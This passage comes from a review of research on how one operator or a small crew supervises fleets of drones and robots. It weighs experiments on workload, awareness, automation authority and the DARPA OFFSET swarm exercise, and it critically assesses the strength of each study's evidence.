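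The nine collaborators were busy 44% of the time, with no significant difference between prompting intervals. In the wider group, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) found in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* that rapid replanning can cause high workload and make the whole system perform worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and rapidly requested new plans at times they chose increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

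One remedy is to let operators decide how often the software interrupts them. Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012), in *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, gave 29 people a dial that set the interval between prompts from 1 to 360 seconds or turned the prompts off. Each person flew three 15-minute missions, with starting intervals of 30, 45 and 120 seconds.

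| Starting interval | Average interval during the mission | Median | Workload rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 65 s | 30 s | 2.8 |
| 45 s | 70 s | 45 s | 2.7 |
| 120 s | 102 s | 93 s | 2.8 |

Operators used the dial in 62% of missions, but the medians show that many stayed at or near the setting they were given. Whoever chooses the default therefore keeps much of the authority over interruptions. Operators found the fewest targets and spent the least time tracking them when the dial started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds.

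Workload did not differ between the three starting intervals, either in the ratings or in the share of time operators were busy. Clare and colleagues conclude that operators used the dial to keep their workload steady. That is plausible, but operators also opened the planning screen about equally often whatever the starting interval, which could explain the similar workload by itself. This does not explain the poorer results at 30 seconds, which perhaps occurred because each prompt broke operators' concentration even when they ignored it.

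Ignoring a prompt is fairly safe in this design because the vehicles continue with the last list the operator approved. But new tasks have to wait until the operator approves another list. A target that appears just after an approval gets no vehicle until then, unless one happens to be free to search nearby.

Operators could also help decide what counts as a good plan. Clare, Cummings and colleagues point out in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* that designers typically choose the factors in a planner's score and fix their weights in advance. In a coastal search, an operator who could change those weights could make a possible life raft count for more than an unsearched harbour, instead of correcting each plan that undervalued the raft.

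### Calling a play

In 2005, Miller and colleagues described Playbook, a system that lets an operator direct automation much as a sports team calls a play, by naming a plan in which everyone already knows their part. IMPACT, a later US military control station for mixed teams of uncrewed vehicles, used the same idea. The operator names a goal, such as inspecting a point, and the software fills in whichever details the operator leaves open, such as the vehicle, route and timing.

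In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, NASA researchers Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues used plays in a simulated control station for drones that map wildfires. They gave ten certified drone pilots four aircraft and three plays: return to base, land at a chosen emergency site, or give one drone's remaining route to another. Pilots could preview a play before carrying it out.

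In half the trials, the pilots also had an assistant. It displayed a risk score from 0 to 100, sent a chat message when the score changed, and selected a suitable play once the score reached 50. The pilot could accept the play, change it, choose another or type "why" for an explanation.

| | Without assistant | With assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots who acted on a failing battery | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
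| Pilots who acted on worsening weather | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 22.4 | 20.9 |
| Self-rated awareness (SART, maximum 46) | 27.4 | 27.3 |

Neither workload nor awareness scores differed significantly. Most pilots without the assistant missed the battery fault, yet they reported a light workload and about as much awareness as pilots who had dealt with it.

Both versions of the station used plays, so the experiment tested the assistant, not the plays themselves. The assistant's warnings were scripted, and the plays it recommended suited the two emergencies. All but one pilot followed the recommendations in those trials, which was good there but could be dangerous if the advice were wrong.

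### Who shifts the work

A division of work that suits a quiet moment may not suit the next minute, so some systems change it during the mission. Clare and colleagues distinguish adjustable autonomy, in which the operator makes the change, from adaptive automation, in which the computer does. Adjustable autonomy keeps authority with the operator, but an overloaded operator has to notice the overload and find time to act on it. Adaptive automation avoids that problem but can surprise the operator by taking over a task or handing it back. Such switches are rarer if the system waits for several overload estimates in a row, as in the work of Heard and colleagues.

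*Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Rauffet, 2021) describes two roles for the software, as a teammate within the team or as a coach above it. A coach that monitors the operator and can reassign work has a kind of authority that an ordinary autopilot lacks.

Software can also adapt what it shows while leaving every decision to the operator. Lim, Choi and Yang (2019), in *Adaptive Ground Control System of Multiple-UAV Operators in a Simulated Environment*, tested this with 30 volunteers who each supervised six simulated aircraft. The aircraft flew themselves, but the volunteers had to check a picture for a target before each aircraft left its mission zone. An eye tracker followed their gaze, and the software used the gaze data and the time remaining to highlight the aircraft they should attend to first. For example, an operator who usually needs three seconds to check a picture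 would do better to start with an aircraft that has four seconds left than with one that has two.

Volunteers made the right decision in 90.4% of tasks with the adaptive display and 88.4% without it, a difference of about three tasks in 170. Changes in their pupils and gaze also suggested lower workload. But the adaptive display also added countdowns and warning colours that depended only on the time remaining, so the experiment cannot show how much of the small gain came from tracking the operator's eyes.

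*Adaptive Autonomy in the Air Force* (Paul, Durrmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary study of whether software should recommend a takeover. Participants flew one simulated Rafale fighter and used information from a drone in STAR-SKY, a simulator from the French company Thales and its research partners. They flew without help, with an autopilot they could switch on, or with software that recommended when it should take control. Average workload was 14.4 out of 20 without help, 13.4 with the autopilot and 12.6 with the recommendations. The share of missed strikes was 33% without help, 12.5% with the autopilot and 8.3% with the recommendations.

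These are real user data, but Paul and colleagues do not report the number of participants or any significance tests. They list the sessions in the same order each time, with unaided flight first and recommendations last. If everyone flew them in that order, practice on a nearly identical mission would account for some of the improvement. The design also allows the software to bypass the pilot when time is short, but none of the reported results cover that mode, which would shift the most authority to the software. Results from pilots directing one aircraft are also a poor guide to supervising a fleet.

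### Authority that moves by itself

*FleetScape* tested adjustable autonomy on a larger scale. Operators wore a headset that showed a miniature city with the drones flying around its buildings. They could let a drone inspect a building by itself, edit its route, or fly it by hand. They could fly only one drone by hand at a time, while the others continued on their own. A drone that lost its satellite position might have to hover until someone helped.

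Six experienced pilots used the system in seven-minute simulated missions with three fleet sizes.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (Bedford scale, 1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Points inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Most of the loss of awareness came between 5 and 10 drones, while output per drone barely changed, so output alone would not have revealed it. The later drop in output per drone is harder to interpret, because 15 drones inspected about 480 of the 532 available points and may have been running out of work. The study had six pilots and no other display for comparison, so it is better evidence about how people adapt than about whether the headset helps.

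The pilots changed how they divided the work as the fleet grew. One said that with few drones he could reroute them to finish the smaller buildings first, but with many he concentrated on keeping them safe. Another thought manual flying no longer made sense with 15 drones. The pilots still had the same formal authority and all three control modes, but they had no time to use them, so in practice the software made more of the decisions.

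### When an explanation helps

An operator can make a better choice about a plan if they know the reason for it, but reading the reason takes time. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang tested this trade-off with 90-second recordings of simulated search missions with several drones, in which the drones explained their own decisions. The researchers analysed answers from 78 online workers, who each watched one of five videos, and from seven people with drone experience, who watched all five. The workers' results were as follows:

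| What the drones reported | Median workload | Viewers aware of every reported event |
|---|---|---|
| A person, by mistake | 66 | 88% |
| Mist | 72.5 | 100% |
| Two events, one by mistake, with brief explanations | 86 | 64% |
| Two events, one by mistake, with detailed explanations | 84.5 | 48% |
| Two events, with one drone asking for manual control | 74 | 70% |

The score rose from 66 to 86 with the number of simultaneous events, and longer explanations did not add to the increase. Two events did not always produce such a high score. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang suggest that the last video was easier because viewers did not have to look back and forth between the map and the camera pictures.

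More detail seems to have reduced viewers' awareness instead. One expert had time to read about only one of the drones, and the most common complaint was "things happening too fast". However, the evidence for a difference between 64% and 48% is weak, because with about 16 viewers per video it amounts to two or three people.

The explanations did not reliably help viewers reject a bad decision. In the first video, five of the seven experts wrongly accepted that the drone had found a person. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that explanations made people more inclined to trust the drones. But every video included some explanation, so the study does not show how much people would have trusted the drones without one.

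When one drone reported an event, more than 80% of the online workers checked its camera picture or wanted to. When two drones reported events and one was wrong, only about 20% looked at both pictures. An explanation helps an operator accept or reject a decision if it points to evidence and leaves time to check it. The experts did much better when a drone whose return command had failed displayed a flashing request for manual control; six of the seven noticed and said they would have taken over.

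The researchers tried to save operators' attention by giving details only when a drone's confidence in its decision was low. This works if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, but in one of the two-event videos a drone made a wrong decision with high confidence. In that case, the operator doesn't get the details when they are most needed.

Several of NASA's pilots, by contrast, wanted the assistant to give its reasons without being asked. In each 15-minute trial, they had one developing problem and a recommendation to judge, so they had more time to use an explanation than someone watching two drones change course at once.

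### The arrangements compared

| Arrangement | Who proposes | Who approves | What happens on silence | Effect on workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management by consent | Software | Operator | The plan waits | No consistent difference from exception in the 2002 experiment |
| Management by exception | Software | Nobody, but the operator can veto | The software acts when time runs out | No consistent difference from consent in the 2002 experiment |
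| Guiding a decentralised planner | Software or operator lists the tasks, and vehicles divide them | Operator approves the list | Vehicles continue with the last approved list | Rapid replanning could raise it; no difference between starting intervals when operators had a dial |
| Plays with NASA's assistant | Assistant or operator | Operator | Drones continue their mission | 20.9 with the assistant, 22.4 without; not significant |
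| Adaptive display by Lim and colleagues | Software highlights an aircraft | Operator chooses which to serve | The aircraft leaves its zone with the task undone | Eye measures suggest a reduction |
| Recommended takeover in STAR-SKY | Software | Pilot | Presumably the pilot keeps control | 12.6 out of 20, against 14.4 unaided; no significance test |
| Switching modes in *FleetScape* | Operator | Operator | Drones continue alone, or hover after some faults | Rose from 4.2 to 6.3 out of 10 as the fleet tripled; modes not compared |

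## Simulations that raise the number of aircraft

The pilots in *FleetScape* reported a higher workload and knew less about their drones as the fleet grew from 5 to 15. Adams and colleagues raised the number of drones by almost as large a factor in their study of Wing's delivery pilots, and workload hardly changed. Both studies used experienced pilots, but the two jobs required very different amounts of work for each drone.

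### Six delivery pilots and 76 drones

Wing's software assigns orders, launches the drones and flies them out and back. The pilot's main decision is whether to pause operations. A pause stops new departures while drones already in the air finish their trips.

Six Wing pilots supervised simulated deliveries around Dallas–Fort Worth using the company's own control screens. In the first one-hour session, three pilots had 10 nests (drone sites) and three had 24, with about 30 drones in the air in both conditions. In a second session on the same day, all six had 24 nests and an average of 76 drones. Both sessions alternated routine ten-minute periods with unexpected events: one crewed aircraft nearby, then two, then bad weather.

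| | 10 nests, fewer drones | 24 nests, fewer drones | 24 nests, more drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Average drones in the air | 27 | 31 | 76 |
| Workload predicted by the model | 78 | 78 | 92 |
| Workload estimated from sensors | 28.5 | 29.4 | 29.2 |
| Workload rated by pilots | 24.0 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Awareness questions answered correctly | 92.6% | 92.6% | 96.3% |

The model, which used the logarithmic formula for monitoring, put every condition above the overload threshold of 60, so anyone using it to plan staffing would have ruled out even the smaller fleet. It was also wrong about which periods would be hardest. With the larger fleet, it predicted a peak of 119 when two crewed aircraft approached, because it was built on the assumption that the pilot would handle each encounter separately. The sensor estimate for that period was 27, the lowest of the session.

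Eye tracking suggests that the extra drones had so little effect because pilots mostly watched crewed aircraft, whose number did not depend on how many drones Wing was flying. About half of the pilots' fixations were on the display of crewed air traffic, and only a fifth were on Wing's delivery screen. Pilots also clicked less with the larger fleet, averaging 206 interactions per session compared with 263.

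### A change in the weather

Most of the wrong answers to the awareness questions came during bad weather. About 52 minutes into the first session, the researchers replaced the weather report with one showing that the wind had risen from 12 to 22 knots, which should have led the pilots to pause operations. The only changes on the screen were the time stamp and the wind code, which went from 16012KT to 17022KT.

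Two minutes later, four of the six pilots had not paused operations. Three still had not done so more than five minutes after the change. Pilots did better in the second session, probably because they had learned to expect bad weather, although one of the four was late again.

The experiment may have made the change unusually hard to notice. The report was plain text on a slide instead of Wing's normal live weather tools, and the researchers did not tell the first two pilots when to expect an update. The results therefore do not measure how often Wing's pilots miss bad weather at work. However, the high average can hide a serious lapse, because a pilot could miss the one event that required action and still score about 90%.

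### Does the study refute the older theory?

The evidence from Adams and colleagues supports the claim that trained pilots can, on average, watch about 76 reliable drones for an hour without coming close to overload. This evidence is valuable because few experiments in this field use working operators and the screens they use on the job. But it does not support the researchers' broader claim that their results "debunk the traditional theory" that supervising more aircraft harms performance. They argue that the theory came from work on ground robots and does not suit highly autonomous drones.

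The broader claim rests on the lack of a significant difference, which does not prove that there was no effect. To show that an effect is negligible, researchers would have to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the data rule it out. Adams and colleagues report no such test. Suppose, for example, that the change in workload between sessions had a standard deviation of 6 points across pilots. With six pilots, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 6 points either side of the average change, so the study could miss a real increase in workload of about a fifth.

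Shillig and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion from similarly weak data, that awareness appeared to decline beyond two drones. Their helicopter pilots took a median of 0.48 seconds to find a named drone when they had two, 0.80 seconds with three and 0.54 seconds with four, but none of the differences was significant.

Another problem with Wing's sessions is that every pilot had the larger fleet second. During the first session, estimated workload in routine periods fell from about 33 to 25 as pilots learned what to expect. With the larger fleet, it fell only from 31 to 28, so by the last routine period it was about 3 points higher than with the smaller fleet. This difference is within the normal variation, but it is in the direction the older theory predicts, and it is not visible in the averages for the whole hour.

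Adams and colleagues did find one significant increase with the larger fleet, a very small one in the later minutes of the period with two crewed aircraft. The extra interactions with 24 nests are hard to interpret because different pilots worked in the two conditions and individual pilots' totals ranged from 83 to 548 interactions per session.

The most important limitation is that the planned events did not include any drone faults. Each session had three crewed aircraft and one change in the weather, regardless of fleet size. Saephan and Sadler (2025), two NASA researchers, write that workload and situational awareness generally change with the number of aircraft. They add that a NASA working group has suggested that the cause is instead the number of exceptions, which are events that need a person's attention.

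Suppose a pilot faces four outside events an hour regardless of fleet size, and each drone needs help once every 50 flying hours. Going from 30 drones to 76 raises the total by 20%, from 4.6 events an hour to 5.5. If each drone instead needs help once every five hours, the total almost doubles, from 10 to 19. Wing's experiment is closer to the first case, so its result may not apply to a less reliable fleet.

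Wing has a commercial interest in showing that one pilot can supervise many drones, and it supplied the pilots, the simulator and some of the staff who ran the sessions. The measurements may still be accurate, but repeating the study with another company's system would strengthen the conclusion.

### Four aircraft over a wildfire

Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* describes a much more demanding simulation by Adams's group, in which certified pilots each supervised four large uncrewed aircraft dropping water or retardant on a wildfire near Sisters, Oregon. The pilots managed all four successfully even in complex situations, but did worse when they had to avoid other aircraft, especially when two entered the area at once from distant places. The university's account does not give scores or the number of participants.

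These pilots therefore had trouble with four aircraft in a situation that Wing's pilots handled with 76. The two jobs differ in several ways:

| | Wing deliveries | Wildfire |
|---|---|---|
| Launching | Software assigns the order and launches the drone | Pilot selects an aircraft, arms it and orders take-off |
| Communication | Pilot monitors a chat window | Pilot answers the air boss by radio and listens to crewed aircraft |
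| Another aircraft approaches | Pilot watches it and, if necessary, pauses all departures | Pilot changes the route of the aircraft at risk |
| One more aircraft in the fleet | One more symbol to watch | More commands, radio calls and possible conflicts |

Wing's pilots can direct the whole fleet with a single command. In the wildfire simulation, each aircraft needs its own commands, and these can overlap with radio calls. The university gives the example of a pilot who, while rerouting one aircraft, cannot make out the air boss's next order.

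At a 2025 meeting summarised by Aptima, Adams compared three uses of drones and concluded that workload and performance changed mainly because of communication rather than the number of aircraft. The wildfire results fit that view. But when each aircraft has its own radio calls, adding aircraft also adds communication, so the number still matters indirectly.

The distance between intruding aircraft also mattered at Wing. In the sessions with fewer drones, the two crewed aircraft were close together on the display, and pilots made 11% fewer fixations than when there was only one crewed aircraft. In the session with more drones, the two were far apart, and pilots made 18% more fixations than with one. Adams and colleagues attribute the increase to the distance, since pilots could no longer take in both aircraft at a glance.

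### Collision warnings with one, three and five aircraft

An earlier NASA study by Monk, Rorie and colleagues, *A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, tested pilots who had to steer each aircraft out of danger themselves. Fifteen active-duty drone pilots each flew three simulated 40-minute missions in busy Californian airspace, controlling one Reaper-type aircraft in one mission, three in another and five in another. The researchers varied the order of the missions, which avoids the practice problem in the Wing study.

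The pilots sent their aircraft to circle over each target for four or five minutes while talking to air traffic control. When another aircraft might come too close, software sounded an alarm and showed which headings and altitudes were safe, but the pilot had to choose and enter the manoeuvre.

| | 1 aircraft | 3 aircraft | 5 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts that ended in a loss of safe separation | 0 of 86 | 1 of 90 | 2 of 89 |
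| Average time to respond to a conflict | 12 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Time off course after avoiding traffic | 46 s | 60 s | 70 s |
| Unnecessary extra time over each target | 16 s | 76 s | 214 s |
| Missions completed | 2.9 | 9.3 | 12.7 |

Safety remained good, with three losses of separation. One came from a slow response, and the other two happened because pilots returned to their course too soon. Pilots responded more slowly on average with several aircraft, mainly because two of their aircraft were sometimes in danger at once. In those events, they first moved the aircraft already selected on the screen, after about 17 seconds, and took about 30 seconds to move the other. Some did not notice the second conflict until a more urgent alarm sounded.

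Efficiency fell much more. With five aircraft, each circled its target about 80% longer than necessary. The first two extra aircraft added about 3.2 missions each, but the next two added only 1.7 each. Pilots said three was about the most they could comfortably manage.

Monk and colleagues trace these delays to actions that had no alarm. Pilots with several aircraft had to remember to check whether a conflict was over or an aircraft had circled for long enough. Wing's pilots had the same difficulty with the change in the weather. Software could remove much of the delay by automatically ending each circling period and returning aircraft to their routes, although it would also have to check that the return path was clear and coordinate with air traffic control. The same pilots might then manage more than three aircraft comfortably, so that limit applies only to the system they used.

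### NASA's later trials

NASA has since built its own control station for this research. *MPATH (Measuring Performance for Autonomy Teaming with Humans) Ground Control Station* (Politowicz, Chancey and colleagues, 2023) describes two early studies in which six operators flew simulated aircraft and seven flew real drones. The operators rated the software highly for usability, but each controlled only one aircraft at a time, so the ratings are weak evidence of how usable it would be for supervising several.

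In another MPATH paper, reported by Aerospace America, researchers considered an increase from four vehicles to ten. Operators who saw still mock-ups of a ten-vehicle display said that monitoring that many would greatly reduce their attention to the rest of the control station. The researchers concluded that the increase would "fundamentally change the task" and would probably require a new display.

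Opinions about still pictures cannot show how well people would perform, so a consultant who attended the presentation read too much into them in taking them as the first practical indication of a limit, at about four aircraft. Politowicz told the magazine that the limit depends on what the operator has to do.

Chancey and Politowicz designed an experiment to separate the effect of the number of vehicles from that of interruptions. Participants watch ten-minute recordings of two or four vehicles in MPATH. A memory task interrupts them at different rates and for different lengths of time, and the researchers then test what the participants know about the vehicles. Chancey and Politowicz expected more vehicles to lower both perception and comprehension. When they presented the design in October 2024, they had tested 8 of a planned 30 people and reported no results.

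In a 2026 NASA test, each supervisor oversaw three simulated aircraft from Wisk, a company developing pilotless passenger aircraft. According to AVweb's *Wisk, NASA Test Single Ground Operator for Three Autonomous Aircraft*, the aircraft flew fixed routes between two airfields in the San Francisco Bay Area, among conventional traffic. Supervisors spoke directly to air traffic controllers in routine flight and when something went wrong. The researchers measured response times, delays, situational awareness and workload.

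The announcement says that the partners completed the trial but gives no results, so it does not show whether supervisors coped with three aircraft. Wisk's *Optimizing Human-System Interaction* also describes the company's own simulator tests without giving figures. Published measurements from NASA or Wisk would be useful because radio work was a large part of the wildfire pilots' job, while Wing's pilots had almost none.

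### Sharing aircraft among a crew

The queueing model described earlier allowed several operators to share a fleet but left out the work of coordinating. *Evaluating the Effects of Task Load, Crew Size, and Work Design* (2025) used a desktop simulation to study how the complexity of an operation grows when several operators have to coordinate several remotely piloted aircraft.

The time spent on coordination can grow quickly as operators are added, because the number of pairs who may need to talk rises faster than the number of operators. Each handover also takes time. A 30-second briefing between two people uses a minute of their combined time, which would be wasteful for a fault that one person can fix in 20 seconds, but worthwhile for one that needs close attention for ten minutes.

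NASA Langley's plan for handing over "unhealthy" aircraft takes this into account. Aptima reports that operators are to consider how quickly they can complete the necessary tasks and whether the aircraft needs sustained attention. The operator who receives a faulty aircraft has not seen the fault develop. Handing over the healthy aircraft instead would leave the fault with the first operator, who knows most about it, but would require more transfers and give the second operator a larger fleet to watch.

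An Army speaker at the same meeting said that soldiers may have to take over aircraft while doing other jobs. In a military handover, the system must also confirm that the new operator is authorized to control the aircraft and that an enemy has not compromised it.

### When the number changes suddenly

A handover can suddenly double the number of aircraft an operator oversees, but most experiments keep the number constant throughout a session. The study of seven-second drone clips by Hunt and colleagues, described earlier, is an exception. Its two online experiments had 16 and 18 participants and used between 4 and 24 drones. The researchers compared workload ratings, from 1 to 7, for the same number of drones after different clips.

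Workload ratings were higher after a small reduction in the number of aircraft and equal or lower after a small increase, but these effects disappeared when the number changed by eight or more. Hunt and colleagues suggest that some workload lingers after a small reduction, while a large change makes people start afresh.

Another possible explanation is that people base each rating on their last one. Someone who has just given a 5 may give another 5 to a slightly easier clip but a lower rating to a much easier one. The ratings would then show how people use the scale rather than how hard they are working. Small changes in the number of aircraft had little effect on accuracy, which fits this explanation too.

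The evidence is too weak to support Hunt and colleagues' proposal that designers add drones gradually and use large changes in their number to clear lingering workload. They report no significance tests, and accuracy fell after large increases. The clips also left out the work of reassigning a lost aircraft's tasks.

### More workload with the same number of vehicles

Workload can also change when an operator monitors only one vehicle. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) asked 18 students and research staff to monitor either a self-driving car or a drone in a simulator. Up to three other vehicles then approached at once. They could come from 8 positions on the ground for the car and 14 positions at three heights for the drone. Participants reported how many vehicles approached, where they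 came from and in what order.

Average workload was about 18% higher with the drone. Participants also rated their situational awareness lower, mainly because the scene demanded more attention and they understood it less well. The drone task had more possible hazard positions and an extra dimension, so the experiment cannot show which of these made it harder.

Wang and colleagues also tested a vest that vibrated in different places to show where hazards were. For the drone, awareness scores averaged 16.0 with screens alone and 21.5 with the vest, whether or not the screens were on. Workload did not differ significantly between screens alone, the vest alone, and both together.

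Participants felt more aware with the vest and no picture than with screens alone. These self-ratings may partly reflect confidence, which a simple vibration could raise without improving understanding. A vest could still draw attention to events that have no alarm, such as the weather change that Wing's pilots missed. With several aircraft, though, the operator would also need to know which one a vibration referred to.

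## Field exercises with one commander and about a hundred robots

Field exercises involve problems that most simulations leave out, such as failing radio links, strong gusts and flat batteries. One of the most detailed records of workload in these conditions comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. OFFSET held its final exercise at Fort Campbell, an army base, in November 2021, with one team led by Raytheon BBN and another by Northrop Grumman. Two people, here called commander A and commander B, took turns commanding the Raytheon team's robots, and Adams and colleagues measured their workload.

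### The town and the robots

The exercise took place in a mock town about 305 metres across, with some 45 buildings among trees, kerbs and power lines. The organisers spread 1,901 printed markers around the town to represent hostile fighters, bombs, medics and pieces of intelligence (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023, *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*). Some markers had a Bluetooth transmitter that could make any robot within range stop its task until a "medic" revived it. The robots had to search the town, find important targets and secure them.

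The Raytheon team had 183 vehicles, made up of 44 ground robots and 139 small multirotor drones, according to *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023). The vehicles were cheap, at about $750 to $3,900 each, and the drones could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes on a battery. On many shifts the team added simulated vehicles, which the commander directed just as he or she did the real ones.

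### Commanding from a virtual table

The commander worked in a room with no view of the robots and wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a model on a table. The commander used hand controllers to turn, move or enlarge the model. Pointing at a robot brought up its battery level, equipment and current task, and a computer voice announced failures.

The team prepared a mission plan before each shift. The plan appeared above the model as a tree of ready-made tactics, similar to the plays described earlier, and the commander could launch dozens of vehicles by pressing one virtual button. The commander could also order new tactics during the mission. To survey a building, for example, the commander selected it, and a central program called the dispatcher chose the nearest free drones with suitable cameras, four for the walls and one for the roof. Each drone then planned its own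 route, inspected its part of the building and flew back.

The commander could instead pick each vehicle by hand, which gave more control but took more effort for every vehicle added.

### How often the commanders were overloaded

The wearable sensors and algorithm described earlier produced 12,181 usable workload estimates over twelve shifts, one every five seconds. The average was 46.6, and 377 estimates (about 3%, or 31 minutes out of 17 hours) reached the overload threshold of 60. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams says that commanders crossed the threshold frequently, but "just for a few minutes at a time". The longest unbroken overload lasted 4 minutes 15 seconds, which is between a fifth and two-fifths of the time a drone can fly on one battery.

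The evidence is weaker than the number of estimates makes it look. Neighbouring estimates share most of their 30 seconds of data, so all the estimates together amount to about 2,000 separate half-minutes from two people. The commanders also used only simulated vehicles in four of the twelve shifts, which were held in a hotel conference room because of rain.

The table shows nine of the shifts. It omits three in which the number of vehicles changed greatly or is unclear.

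| Commander | Vehicles available | Estimates in overload |
|---|---|---|
| A | 26 simulated | 9.5% |
| A | 31 real | 0% |
| A | 80 simulated | 0.9% |
| A | 74 real, 20 simulated | 2.2% |
| A, sharing command with B | 140 real, 50 simulated | 0% |
| B | 26 simulated | 0% |
| B | 27 real | 2.3% |
| B | 55 real, 25 simulated | 3.3% |
| B | 91 real, 30 simulated | 7.7% |

Commander A had by far the most overload with one of the smallest fleets. Commander B's overload rose with fleet size, but B had the largest fleet on the day important visitors came to watch, which made the job harder in other ways.

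### What caused the peaks

The visitors watched for the first 35 minutes of the shift on 16 November. In that period, 16% of B's estimates were in overload, compared with 5% afterwards. B rated their stress at the maximum of 7 shortly before the start. But the team had also changed the task for the occasion, aiming to launch all 91 real vehicles at once and keep as many as possible moving. The pressure of an audience, the extra work, or both could explain these figures.

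Launching so many vehicles together caused traffic jams. Brown and Adams explain that DARPA deliberately kept the launch area small. The robots' satellite positioning could be wrong by up to five metres, so the team placed them five metres apart. A drone that could not find a clear path had to hover while it replanned, which drained its battery. Commanders normally waited for blocked vehicles to free themselves, but with visitors watching, B stepped in early and wrote new tactics to get them moving.

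B's highest estimate, 70.2, came seven minutes into the shift, when B was trying to find out which drones were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their tasks or been disabled. The longest overload of the day lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds and began after the visitors had left. B was then working out how many vehicles were still active and how many drones needed new batteries. In both cases, much of B's work was finding out what had already happened to the fleet.

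The clearest evidence that the number of robots was not the main cause comes from the next day. The radio network kept failing, and the 4-minute overload occurred while the team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated vehicles. B was writing tactics by hand and could not get them through. About half an hour later, with the system working again, B had more than 100 simulated vehicles on tasks, and B's workload estimates mostly stayed in the normal range.

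Later in the same shift, the team launched real drones in gusts of up to 28 miles an hour, and some of the older ones began to fall. Colleagues asked B to order the drones back, but B could not do so at first because B's display had stopped receiving their positions. B's estimated workload rose again.

Commander A felt "red lined" when A could not trust the dispatcher to choose vehicles. On one shift, it would assign real drones as readily as simulated ones, so A had to pick out the simulated drones individually, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the launch area. On another occasion, the display was at least half a minute behind events, and A said, "We were flying blind." Both commanders also found that talking to teammates added to their workload, especially when one colleague kept switching between asking for information and asking for new tasks.

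Most of these peaks came when the automation stopped doing its part of the work and the commander had to compensate. *Melding LLM and temporal logic for reliable human-swarm collaboration in complex scenarios* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an experiment where 18 volunteers instructed a group of robots through a language model. Heart rate and skin response suggested less pressure when the robots completed a sequence of tasks unaided, and more when the sequence failed and the volunteer had to return to the language model.

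The number of robots can still affect the commander's workload indirectly. Vehicles block one another more often when more of them share a small launch area, and each long blockage may need the commander's help. Simulated vehicles never blocked one another in this system, so adding them did not create this extra work.

### What the commanders thought

The commanders' own ratings averaged 33, while the sensor-based estimates averaged 46.6. On the day of the visit, B gave 13 ratings, and the first five were all lower than the estimates for the same minutes. B gave one of these during the overload of 3 minutes 35 seconds, a rating of 39 when the estimate was about 61.

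B may have been too absorbed to notice how hard the work was. But the estimate may also have been too high, because it included a physical load of 63 that stress and fatigue had probably inflated. Some of the recorded overload may therefore not reflect the work itself.

The commanders' memories do not match the estimates either. After the exercise, Adams and colleagues asked whether overload had ever kept them from sustaining their effort or performance. A described such moments and B recalled none, although 4.8% of B's estimates were in overload, compared with 1.7% of A's.

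### How much the exercise proves

The evidence from Adams and colleagues supports the conclusion that two experts could each keep a fleet of 100 varied robots working through long shifts, with an estimated workload usually below the threshold. This is narrower than their answer of "Yes!" to the question of whether one person can supervise such a fleet. Both commanders had helped develop the system for four years and used its virtual-reality interface for three to eight hours a week. A newly trained soldier might need longer to write tactics or recognise a fault.

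The study also does not show how overload affected the commanders. Adams and colleagues report that the commanders completed their missions, but give no performance scores for the periods of overload and no test of situational awareness. The workload figures themselves depend partly on the substitute values for visual load and noise described earlier.

The figure of 100 robots counts every vehicle B used, and many were not active at the same time because hazards quickly disabled a large number of them. On the day of the visit, B deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total later reached 103, including simulated ones.

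Finding things was also easier than it would be in a real town, since the robots only had to recognise printed markers. A system that had to identify people or weapons would make more mistakes, and Adams and colleagues expect that checking them could increase the commander's workload. The team had tried live video in earlier exercises, but it was of little use outdoors because the pictures were poor and the vehicles often lost contact.

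### The people behind the commander

The commander was the only person who gave the robots orders, but many other people kept them working. Safety spotters stood around the town, and a crew changed the drones' batteries by hand. Someone carried a Bluetooth device through the launch area to revive disabled drones. Another team member ran the dispatcher in a separate part of the command centre. The experimenter passed on radio messages that needed the commander's reply.

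Other people also made some of the decisions. A team member told the commander which plans and tactics to launch, such as surveying a particular building in the north-west corner. The workload figures are therefore for someone who turned instructions into commands and dealt with the results, but did not always have to decide what the mission needed next.

The Northrop Grumman team divided the work more formally. Taranta and colleagues list five roles:

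| Role | Main work |
|---|---|
| Swarm commander | Sets the aims, makes the plan and changes it as events unfold |
| Swarm operator | Turns the plan into tactics and sends them to the robots |
| Swarm health engineer | Watches the network and repairs faults remotely |
| Field operations officer | Runs launches, recovery, maintenance and safety |
| Field support | Places, retrieves and prepares the robots |

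The team's operator, rather than its "commander", directly commanded the robots by drawing symbols on a map with a mouse. One opening plan sent out every available vehicle with only nine tactics. By the end of the exercise, a single operator had controlled 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground.

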